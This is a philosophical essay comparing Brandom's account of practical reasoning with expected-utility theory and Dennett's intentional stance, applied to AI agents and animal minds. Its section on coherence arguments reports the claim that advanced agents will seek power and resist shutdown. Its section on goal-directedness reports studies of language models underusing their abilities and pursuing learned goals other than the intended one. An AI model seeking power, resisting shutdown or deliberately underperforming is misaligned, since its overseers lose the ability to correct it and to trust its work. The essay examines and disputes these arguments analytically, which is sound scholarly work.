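"Shall" expresses an intention here, whereas "will" would express a prediction. Brandom attributes to the American philosopher Donald Davidson the view that each inference is missing a premise: that Tom wants to stay dry, that bank employees have to wear neckties, or that it is wrong to hurt people for no purpose. Brandom replies that the inferences are already good material inferences without these premises, like the step from "blue" to "coloured". Words such as "want", "have to" and "wrong" let people state that they endorse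 a pattern of practical inference, just as "if" let Ines state what she inferred from Prussian blue.

The three patterns differ in whom they are good for. Someone who accepts the umbrella inference for Tom will also accept that Tom should stand under an awning if only the awning will keep him dry, or stay in the car if only the car will. To treat all these inferences as good for Tom is to attribute to him a preference for staying dry. The necktie inference is good for anyone who works at the bank, whatever they want, and even if they can't see that they have a reason to wear one. The gossip inference is good for everyone, regardless of job or preferences.

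Brandom doesn't claim that his list is complete. He accuses followers of David Hume of forcing every reason into the first pattern, and followers of Kant of forcing every reason into the third.

### The Humean reply

Humeans hold that a person's reasons for acting depend on what she desires. They can object that the umbrella inference fails if Tom doesn't want to stay dry. Brandom answers that a contrary desire, such as the desire to sing and dance in the rain like Gene Kelly, would defeat the inference. But he says an inference can be open to defeat without having a hidden premise, as with the struck match.

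This answer works less well if Tom has no desire either way. If he is on his way home to shower and doesn't care whether he gets wet, the rain gives him no reason to open his umbrella, even though he has no contrary desire. Brandom can say that people who know this won't treat the pattern of inference as good for Tom. But then Tom's wants determine which inferences are good for him, and the disagreement is mostly about whether to call those wants premises or licences to infer.

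Brandom has one argument for calling it a licence. Even if Tom adds "I want to stay dry" to his premises, he still has to infer an intention from them. If every such inference needed a further premise, he would face the library clerk's regress. Some practical inferences must therefore be good without a premise that endorses them, but this doesn't show that the umbrella inference is one of them.

The other two inferences matter more. Humeans will say that the bank's dress code gives Tom a reason to wear a necktie only if doing so serves something he wants, such as keeping his job. Brandom separates having a reason from being moved by it, so on his view a colleague can truly say that Tom has a reason to wear one even if Tom doesn't care. But if Tom asks why he should care, the colleague will probably mention the risk of being fired, which supports the Humeans. The inference about gossip is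 harder for them to explain. People who learn that Tom enjoys hurting others don't usually withdraw their criticism of him. Humeans can reply that the criticism expresses what the critics want. Brandom describes the practice of criticism more accurately, but he doesn't prove that someone who rejects its norms is bound by them.

### Preferences as numbers

The rival model rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses it to introduce agents that maximize utility. The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

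- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and the same goes for any other odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. However bad Z is, a small enough chance of Z is worth taking to get X instead of Y.

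According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function u represents them. The agent then prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. If L(ω) is the probability that lottery L gives outcome ω, then:

EU(L) = the sum of L(ω) × u(ω) over all outcomes ω

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes nothing about the preferences.

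Suppose Tom most wants to be dry with his hands free, would next choose to be dry but carrying an umbrella, and least wants to be wet. We can give the best outcome a utility of 10 and the worst a utility of 0. To find the middle value, we ask Tom which gamble between the best and worst outcomes would be exactly as good as carrying the umbrella for certain. If he says a gamble with an 80% chance of the best, the middle outcome has a utility of 8. With a 30% chance of rain, his options are:

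EU(take the umbrella) = 8

EU(leave it at home) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

He should take the umbrella. If the chance of rain were 10%, leaving it would score 9, and he should leave it. The two options score the same at 20%. Brandom's umbrella inference doesn't include this threshold.

The utilities summarize Tom's preferences, so they can't explain why he has them. The theorem implies that he chooses *as if* he were maximizing a number, not that he has one in mind.

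### Paying to go round in a circle

The theorem does not imply that anyone ought to satisfy its axioms. Philosophers and economists have argued for transitivity with the money pump. In this argument, a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will always pay 1 to swap what she has for something she prefers. She starts with A and 100 in cash.

| Trade | She then has | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 100 |
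| Pays 1 to swap A for C | C | 99 |
| Pays 1 to swap C for B | B | 98 |
| Pays 1 to swap B for A | A | 97 |

She has A again and is 3 poorer. After ten cycles she would be 30 poorer.

She can escape this pump by looking ahead. Suppose she knows that there will be three offers and that refusing one ends the trading. She would accept the third offer if she got that far, so accepting the second would leave her with A and 97. She would rather have C and 99, so she refuses the second trade, having paid once for something she prefers to A. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a stricter test. A requirement of rationality is real only if someone who violates it would, in some possible situation, pay for what she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which choices she would face.

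### Ends, mistakes and conflicts

Suppose Tom's gossip is about a colleague's affair and would make a good story at lunch. Expected-utility theory takes Tom's preferences as given. For Brandom, some of Tom's ends come from his wants, some from his job, and some from norms that apply to everyone, so Tom can have a reason to keep quiet that he never chose.

If Tom simply enjoys humiliating people, he doesn't violate the axioms as long as his preferences are consistent. Hume accepted a more extreme case when he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. The orthogonality thesis, which a later section discusses, separates intelligence from ends in a similar way. On Brandom's account, others can ask what entitles Tom to his end and reject "I enjoy it" as an answer. But they have to rely on inferences that they endorse, and if Tom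 doesn't endorse them, Brandom offers no final score to settle the disagreement.

The two accounts also differ about which mistakes Tom can make. If we infer his preferences from his choices, and the choices satisfy the axioms, he can't fail to maximize his expected utility. He can only have false beliefs, for example about the weather. Brandom allows for more kinds of mistake. Tom can act without being entitled to his intention, or he can say "I should keep quiet" and tell the story anyway. Brandom treats "I should" as attributing a commitment to oneself, as one might to someone else, and "I shall" as acknowledging it. Weakness of will occurs when attributing the commitment to oneself doesn't lead one to acknowledge it. A decision theorist can also say that Tom went against his real preference, but she then needs evidence of that preference besides what he did, which is the difficulty with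 inferring rewards from behaviour.

Expected-utility theory handles conflicting reasons better than Brandom's account does. Suppose telling the story is worth 2 to Tom, but he would count it as a loss of 50 if the colleague's husband heard it. If the chance of that is 10%, telling has an expected utility of 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3, compared with 0 for keeping quiet. If the chance is 2%, the expected utility is 1, and Tom should tell the story. Brandom says only that competing desires give provisional reasons and that a further premise can defeat a practical inference. His account can therefore record which reason won, but not how strong it was or what level of risk would change the result. Canale's *Inferential Authority in Practical Reasoning* describes a theory of practical reasoning as a theory of how to figure out what to do, and Brandom's theory is unfinished by that standard.

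The philosopher Joseph Heath combines the two approaches. Swindal (2013) explains in *Norms and Causes* that Heath keeps instrumental and game-theoretic models but adds constraints based on norms. These constraints help with collective action problems, in which each person gains by breaking a rule but everyone is worse off if they all break it. Tom, for example, might first rule out betraying a confidence and then choose the best of his remaining options. He would use numbers to account for his uncertainty without having to assign a numerical value to every obligation.

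### Redescribing the outcomes

Decision theorists can also include obligations in the descriptions of outcomes, so that "getting a laugh" and "getting a laugh by betraying a confidence" have different utilities. This lets the theory represent almost anything Tom might care about. But without limits on such redescriptions, any behaviour is consistent with the theory.

The woman in the money pump may prefer having A after three trades to having A at the start. Her preferences are then not cyclic, because these are different outcomes. Perhaps she enjoys trading, as passengers enjoy a boat trip that returns them to the same pier, in which case she is no more exploited than they are.

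Rohin Shah gives a general recipe in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does at each step and less to any other behaviour. Even a robot that only twitches therefore perfectly maximizes some utility function.

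This leaves the theory unable to predict behavior, because nobody could write down the robot's utility function without already knowing when it would twitch. By contrast, Tom's answer about the gamble let us predict what he would do if the chance of rain were different. We also could no longer use the theory to criticize preferences. No preference could be cyclic, so the woman who paid 3 to get back to A would have made no mistake.

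One remedy is to count only states of the world at a given time as outcomes. Shah accepts that this makes the theorem more interesting, but he says such outcomes leave out some of what people care about. For example, whether Tom has kept a promise depends on what he said earlier. Shah also says we have no reason to assume an AI's preferences would be limited to such outcomes. Another remedy is to allow only distinctions that an agent could sensibly care about. Tom can sensibly distinguish an umbrella he bought from one he stole, but perhaps not one he picked up at 9:04 from one he picked up at 9:05. The expected-utility formula doesn't determine which distinctions are sensible, so the decision theorist has to decide what counts as a reason.

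Brandom's account is open to similar abuse. Someone could credit the robot with the inference "It is 9:04, so I shall twitch", and add another for every later twitch. Brandom attributes practical commitments only to creatures whose behaviour is largely intelligible, but judging that also relies on our sense of what a good reason is. On his account, though, we can also ask the woman why she kept trading and see whether her answer fits with what else she says and does. Even though her answer could be wrong, this test distinguishes her from the robot, which can't give one.

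### Whether capable agents must maximize utility

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rationality *requires* people to satisfy the axioms. In AI safety, many writers have used similar arguments to predict that advanced machines *will* satisfy them. A requirement and a prediction are different things, as a speed limit that every driver breaks makes clear. In *there are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley sets out the prediction as an argument with two premises:

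1. By certain "coherence theorems", an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, meaning ones that are worse than an available alternative in some way it cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't choose dominated strategies.

The conclusion is that such agents can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Writers often add that the agents will therefore seek power and resist shutdown.

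Shah's recipe undermines this last step. Even the twitching robot maximizes a utility function, so we can't conclude that a machine will seek power just because it maximizes one. Shah accepts that people may well build machines that pursue goals, but he says this would follow from facts about the builders, not from the theorem. Ronny Fernandez replies in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that we should ask when it is a good idea to *model* something as a maximizer. He argues that if the model is worth using, the thing's behaviour will seem goal-directed to us. Fernandez's criterion excludes the robot, whose utility function doesn't help us predict its behaviour, but it doesn't tell us which machines people will build.

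Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that the arguments still describe a pressure, because an agent that cares about several things and trades them off inconsistently can get more of what it wants by becoming consistent. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about results, such as an investor who keeps buying back shares she has just sold at a loss, but it gives the twitching robot no reason to change.

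Thornley attacks the first premise, arguing that none of the theorems cited for it proves what the argument needs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem is, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Part of this dispute is about whether to call these results "coherence theorems", since they are real theorems about agents that are consistent in some sense. Thornley's argument about completeness is more substantive.

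Suppose a woman can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still can't rank them with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness. Suppose she starts with the egg and a dollar. She swaps them for the album, which she doesn't consider worse, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing.

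Her preferences allowed her to make both trades but didn't require it. Thornley says she can protect herself with a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has given up the egg with the dollar, so she won't accept the egg without it, and she keeps the album. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which trades are coming, the policy never makes her act against a preference. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they can't be used against her either.

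The policy makes her choices depend on what she has turned down. Once she has the album, she refuses the bare egg just as someone who preferred the album would. Her behaviour may therefore become more like that of an agent with complete preferences, though her original preferences didn't determine which option she would take. Thornley's case against the claim that avoiding losses *requires* complete preferences is strong, but it doesn't show that the machines people build will have incomplete ones.

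Whether gaps in preferences survive may depend on how people train machines. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people whose judgements developers use to align AI systems generally have to choose one of the alternatives they compare, and can't answer that the two are incomparable. A rater who finds one answer kinder and the other more accurate must pick one, and the data then record a preference that she may not have. The paper proposes giving up completeness where utilities compete, and keeping a separate score for each utility instead of a single total.

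Levine gives two reasons to expect agents that look like utility maximizers. Agents with exploitable preferences lose to their competitors, and reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, builds in an explicit objective. The second reason helps fill the gap that Shah found. If developers reward a trading agent for its profit at the end of the day, buying and selling in circles will lower its reward. Training will therefore tend to remove that habit, and is unlikely to make the agent prefer circular trading for its own sake.

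But a reward used in training doesn't necessarily become the agent's goal, as the CoinRun agent showed when it ran past the coin. Levine also notes that the classical model assumes unlimited computing power, since the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. Real agents have to take shortcuts, and training corrects only the mistakes that reduce their reward. The trading agent might have consistent preferences about shares but cyclic preferences about things it never traded in training.

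## Two ways of attributing goals to a machine

The owner of a trading agent will probably say that it wants to make money, whether or not its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory. Daniel Dennett thinks she is right to say so if doing so helps her predict what the agent will do. For Brandom, such a prediction could succeed even if the agent had never undertaken a commitment, so its success doesn't show that the agent has goals in the same sense as its owner.

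### Predicting a chess program

Suppose a woman is playing chess against a computer program and has just attacked its queen. Dennett describes three ways in which she could predict its reply, which he calls stances:

- From the physical stance, she uses the laws of physics and the physical make-up of the thing. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope. For the program, she would have to calculate the currents in billions of transistors.
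- From the design stance, she ignores the physics and assumes that the thing works as its designers intended. If she knows that the program compares positions four moves ahead and picks the move with the best score, she can work through the same comparison.
- From the intentional stance, she treats the program as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It wants to win and believes that its queen is in danger, so it will probably move the queen or protect it.

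The last prediction takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the code, but it also assumes that the program plays well. A badly written program could work exactly as designed and still leave its queen to be captured.

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett examined systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes a passage in which Dennett says that the success of this approach, the intentional stance, is "settled pragmatically", whether or not the object really has beliefs. Dennett later dropped this reservation and held that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably, over a wide range of cases, is a believer in the fullest sense.

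Dennett argues that beliefs are more than a convenience for people who can't do the physics, using the example of a Martian who can. A woman on the telephone asks her husband to bring home a bottle of wine, and an Earthling who overhears her predicts that a car will soon arrive and someone will get out with a bottle. The Martian can calculate the same result from the particles. But Dennett says, in a passage reproduced in *The intentional stance*, that the Earthling's success would look inexplicable to anyone who lacked the intentional strategy. The prediction would still have come true if the husband had taken a different road or gone to a different shop. A Martian who calculated only the actual journey would miss what all these journeys have in common.

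### The interpreter's own goals

To predict the chess program's move, the woman has to reason. She takes it that the program wants to win and that its queen is under attack, infers that it will move the queen, and has to think again if it doesn't. Brandom objects that Dennett's account takes this reasoning for granted. In *Making It Explicit*, he distinguishes simple intentional systems, whose behaviour others can interpret, from interpreting intentional systems, which can also interpret others. The program is a simple intentional system, and its goal derives from somebody's interpretation of it. If the woman's goals also derived from an interpretation, someone else would have to supply it, and we could then ask where that person's goals came from.

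Dennett can reply that a believer has to be *predictable* from the intentional stance, whether or not anyone makes the predictions. The pattern in the husband's behaviour existed before anyone overheard the telephone call. This reply stops the regress, but it doesn't explain the woman's own reasoning. Her predictions can be good or bad, and she has to treat a failed prediction as a reason to change her mind. Someone could predict that she will do so, but Brandom would say that this doesn't explain why she ought to.

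Brandom's own solution is a community whose members interpret each other by keeping score, so that no outsider has to supply their commitments. However, *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation* (Laurier, 2001) argues that the scorekeepers' practical attitudes are best seen as already intentional, although they don't involve concepts. If Laurier is right, Brandom also starts from attitudes that are about something, without fully explaining how they come to be about it. Brandom's objection still holds against Dennett's view as an account of interpreters, but it gives no reason to stop predicting what a chess program will do.

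### Turning prediction into a score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's test into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time.

The calculation needs the mouse's policy, a description of how its moves lead to outcomes, and a utility function that the mouse might be maximizing. Here the function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. There are then four steps:

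1. For each level of success that a mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the highest entropy avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. In this example, the resulting behaviours all have the form P(towards the cheese) = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β). The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β rises it gets closer to always choosing the cheese.
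2. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. This is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of exactly 0.8.
3. Score this prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
4. Subtract the score of someone who gives each direction a probability of one half, which is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

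| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% (optimal) | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

In the last row, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always takes it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They note that one could add a minus sign for mice that do worse than chance. For the same reason, a mouse that always takes the cheese also gets 0.69 for the goal of *missing* it. The score therefore can't rule out that the woman who orders black coffee is an anti-rational agent who hates it.

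MEG does deal with the twitching robot, which maximizes a utility function that rewards whatever it does. If the utility function may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only goals about things other than those actions, such as the cheese. A language model's actions are the text it produces, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring it on that text would not be very insightful. A low score doesn't show that a system has no goal, because the researchers may have tested the wrong one.

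Success at an easy goal also counts for less. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal and computed the best policy for each size. The best policy's score for the stated goal fell as the area grew, because more policies would have reached it anyway. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose the simpler test of whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that give rewards in only a few situations.

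MEG depends on what a system does in the conditions where researchers observe it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If the cheese is usually on the right and experimenters start putting it on the left, a mouse that can learn of the change will start going left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it perfectly, but the rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

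Kenton and colleagues describe such systems as "moved by reasons", a phrase they take from Dennett. The phrase means less here than it would for Brandom. The position of the cheese explains why the mouse turns left, but nobody can challenge the mouse to defend its choice.

### How hard language models try

A system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. Their measure is:

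GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A weak model can score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

The researchers gave models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but the measurements were inaccurate, so it needed several to get a good estimate. The researchers also recorded each model's errors when it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated which blocks it would have chosen for the tower if it had estimated every height that well. Suppose that random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 16.2 and the model's real ones 15.9. The model's score is its real gain over random towers divided by the simulated gain, or 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.75.

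In the other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers while some of their actions went wrong at random, or do all of this after measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when a task involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. The models' ranking was similar across the tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

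Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it still performed far below what its abilities allowed.

In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then added "for now, I'll proceed". Brandom would call this weakness of will in a person, but the score shows only that the tower was shorter than it could have been.

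These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The test also covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, in which case a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal well.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds evidence from inside a model to evidence from behaviour. In its behavioural tests, irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected the agent, but changes that left the task equally difficult did not. It also uses probes, which are tools for finding information in a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses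 it. To show that, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

### A thermostat, a game-player and a travel assistant

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees. If we say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, we can correctly predict that it will turn the heating on after someone opens a window and the room cools. But a one-line description of its design gives the same prediction, so saying that it wants something adds almost nothing. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett complains that Dennett often writes as if treating something as a believer needed no justification, which counts thermostats as believers and "makes some people's blood boil". One possible justification is that describing something in terms of beliefs and goals reveals a pattern that a mechanical explanation would miss,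 but the thermostat has no such pattern.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat is not an agent by itself. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the device on in cold rooms, making them colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Anyone can set the thermostat to 18 degrees by turning the dial, but not by giving it a reason to aim for that temperature.

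Attributing a goal is much more useful with a chess program. A beginner can't predict a strong program's moves, but she can confidently predict that it will beat her. The best evidence that it has the goal of winning comes from positions unlike those in its training, because an agent may have learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, one contributor argues that the intentional stance explains the human concept of agency but can't support arguments about AI risk without evidence such as how a system works inside. Another replies that we could require the predictions to hold in new situations, but that this would also depend on assumptions about how the system works.

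If the program is a trained network that no longer changes, Kenton and colleagues would usually call the training process the agent, not the network. The program also can't drop its goal for a reason. A human opponent might agree to let a nervous child win, or refuse because the child would notice. The program's owner can only lower its playing strength.

The third machine is a language model that can search for train tickets and pay for them. A man asks it for the cheapest ticket to Leeds. The evidence that it has the goal of finding one is that it compares fares, tries another website when one fails, and uses its abilities as fully as Everitt and colleagues require. Attributing this goal to it lets him predict that it will find a cheap ticket, even if he doesn't know which sites it will visit. The objection that it only predicts the next word is an example of what Millière and Buckner call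 the redescription fallacy, because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does.

Unlike the other two machines, the assistant can respond to an objection. If the man writes that the cheapest train arrives after his meeting, it will probably look for an earlier one and explain the change. It may have given up the goal of finding the cheapest train for a reason, or his message may have just reset the goal, as turning a dial resets a thermostat. He could test this by also giving it a bad reason, such as that the ticket number is odd. If it dropped the cheapest train for that too, the dial would be the better comparison. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that a language model is an autonomous agent, partly because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. The man did supply the goal here, but employees also take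 on goals from their employers and can still object to them. A later section discusses whether a language model's replies amount to commitments.

### What a commitment adds to a prediction

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Several philosophers have recently applied it to language models, including Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). Lederman and Mahowald, in "Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?" (2024), begin with the rival view that language models only pass on information, as photocopiers do. They argue that even a model's new sentences could inherit their meaning from the human texts it learned from. This is harder to defend when a model makes up a name for something no human text has mentioned. An interpretationist can say that the model intends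 the name to refer to that thing.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. Representation alone doesn't give a model goals, since a street map represents a city but has no goals.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs have literal meanings only if there are certain intentions behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. An interpretationist would reject the second premise if attributing such intentions to a model explained its outputs well.

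Interpretationists can also object to Brandom on practical grounds. Suppose a manager has to decide which of two travel assistants to trust with the company's credit card. The assistants behave identically in every test, and she has every reason to think they always will. A philosopher tells her that one of them undertakes commitments and the other doesn't. If this makes no difference to what either will do, it doesn't help her choose between them.

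Brandom can reply that attributing a commitment isn't meant as a prediction. A landlord who says that a tenant owes him rent isn't forecasting that she will pay. But attributing the debt is useful to him, because he can remind her of it, refuse to renew the lease or take her to court, and these steps often affect what she does. If an assistant buys the wrong ticket, the manager will demand a refund from the company that sells the assistant. Attributing commitments to the assistant itself is useful to her only if holding it to them changes what it does.

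She can test for that by showing the assistant that a fare it called refundable isn't, then seeing whether it also corrects the travel budget that relied on the refund and checks the conditions of the next ticket without a reminder. An assistant that did this would be easier to work with than one that needed a separate correction each time, and she could predict its behaviour by working out what its earlier claims committed it to. If having commitments meant more than having abilities like these, she could ignore the rest when choosing an assistant. But the test depends on her own norms, because she has to judge which corrections the assistant *ought* to make.

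## Whether an agent without language can reason

Linguistic rationalism is the view that only participants in a language have concepts and reasons. On this view, a chimpanzee may be very good at finding food without ever thinking that there is food in the box it chooses. The chimpanzee can't say why it chose that box, and nobody can raise an objection with it, whereas the manager can tell her travel assistant that a fare isn't refundable because both of them use language. In *Computational Aspects of Autonomous Discursive Practices*, Giovagnoli calls a similar view "linguistic pragmatism" and attributes it to Sellars, Davidson and Dummett. Brandom holds it too, although he and Davidson argue for it differently.

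### Davidson's argument from surprise

Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, asks what makes an animal, or anything else, rational. He declines to decide whether dolphins or politicians qualify, or whether only their origin prevents computers from being rational. His criterion is having propositional attitudes, such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is so. He argues that these require language:

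1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs can be surprised when one of them turns out to be wrong.
3. To be surprised, it must be aware of a contrast between what it believed and how things are.
4. To be aware of this contrast, it must have the concept of a belief, as something that can be true or false.
5. Only a creature that uses language can have the concept of a belief.

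In Davidson's example, retold on the blog Notes from the Wired, someone believes there is a coin in her pocket, looks, and finds none. She is surprised, but she wouldn't be if she had no belief about the coin. Davidson supports step 5 by arguing that people learn the difference between true and false beliefs by talking to others about a world they share. He admits that he can't show there is no other way to learn it.

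Step 4 is the weakest. Suppose a dog runs to the cupboard, finds the biscuit tin gone, and stops to sniff around. The dog has to register that the cupboard doesn't match what it expected, but it may not have to think about its own expectation.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that the premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes meaning between them, which makes the argument invalid. If the phrase means some grasp of an objective world, surprise may well require it, but perhaps a creature can have that grasp without language. If it means understanding that someone can believe something false, surprise doesn't seem to require it. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, describes a test of this understanding that uses no words. A helper watches someone hide a reward in one of two boxes. The boxes are switched while the helper is away, so she points to the wrong one when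 she returns. Children under four generally follow her advice, while children over five choose the other box. But three-year-olds are already surprised when a present turns out to be an empty box.

Davidson is also an interpretationist, which seems to support the view that animals have beliefs. As Roskies points out, he would attribute beliefs to a person who stayed silent, and we can explain much of what animals do by attributing beliefs to them too. *Roskies’ reconstruction of Davidson*, a commentary on her paper, suggests that agents may need a concept of belief to justify their actions, but not to have beliefs.

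### Brandom's argument from assertion

Brandom starts from justification, so he doesn't need the step about surprise. He treats claiming as the most fundamental speech act, and a belief as the kind of commitment people undertake when they make claims. Such commitments exist only where people hold each other to them, so a creature that takes no part in that practice has no beliefs.

In his 2018 lectures, Brandom distinguishes concepts that only label things from concepts that describe them, and offers this distinction as a lesson for psychologists who study primates. A parrot that says "red" only labels things, because it draws no conclusions from the word.

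Brandom's position is safer than Davidson's because he can accept almost any discovery about what animals can do. But he assumes that inference begins with claims. If an animal combined two pieces of information to work out where its food was, it would seem to make an inference without claiming anything.

### Reasons that work in only one setting

Susan Hurley thinks linguistic rationalists pay too much attention to reasons for belief. In *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), she argues that animals can have reasons for action that are good only in particular contexts, which she calls "islands of practical rationality".

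She requires such an agent to be able to combine its ends with different means and to be able to make mistakes. Rats meet the first requirement in one activity and fail it in another. Their lever pressing depends on what it achieves, so they press less when it no longer produces food. But they keep approaching the place where food usually arrives, even when approaching it stops the food from coming.

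Hurley argues that an agent can meet both requirements without being able to apply what it knows to every subject. In Hurley's hypothetical example, a monkey might see that A dominates B and that B dominates C, and treat A as dominant over C without having seen the two together. The same monkey might be unable to use two similar comparisons to work out which of three trees has the most fruit.

Her main illustration is a chimpanzee called Sheba. The psychologist Sarah Boysen let Sheba point to one of two dishes of sweets, then gave that dish to another chimpanzee. Sheba kept pointing to the fuller dish, and so got fewer sweets. She had already learned the numerals 1 to 4. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, Sheba immediately began to point to the smaller number, but when the sweets returned, she went back to pointing to the fuller dish.

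Sheba may have understood the rule all along but been unable to stop herself from pointing at a big pile of sweets. Hurley doubts this because of a later experiment in which chimpanzees chose between sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other. Sweets should be especially hard to resist next to a numeral, yet three of the five animals did as well as they did when choosing between two numerals. A linguistic rationalist could welcome the result because symbols made the difference, although four numerals are not a language and Sheba didn't use them to claim anything.

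Hurley admits that she has no conclusive argument that animals can make mistakes. The monkey that fails with the trees may be misapplying a general rule, or correctly following a rule that covers only dominance. She replies that this gerrymandering problem is just as hard in the case of people who can talk. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees that animals aren't just bundles of habits, but doubts that everyday concepts such as belief and intention are the right way to describe how they control their behaviour.

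### Choosing a cup by exclusion

In *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes* (2004), Josep Call tested whether apes can combine information in this way. He gave chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans a choice between two cups, one of which contained food. Sometimes he showed them only the inside of the empty cup, or shook only the empty cup, which made no sound. As a group, the apes chose the other cup, although they had neither seen nor heard the food. Control tests ruled out a general liking for noisy cups, a dislike of cups that moved silently, and learning during the study. Call concluded that the apes understood that food causes the noise.

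With two cups, however, an ape that avoids the empty one will get the food without working out where it is. Call rejects avoidance as the explanation for apes' responses in two tasks with three cups in *The “avoid the empty cup” hypothesis does not explain great apes’ responses* (2022).

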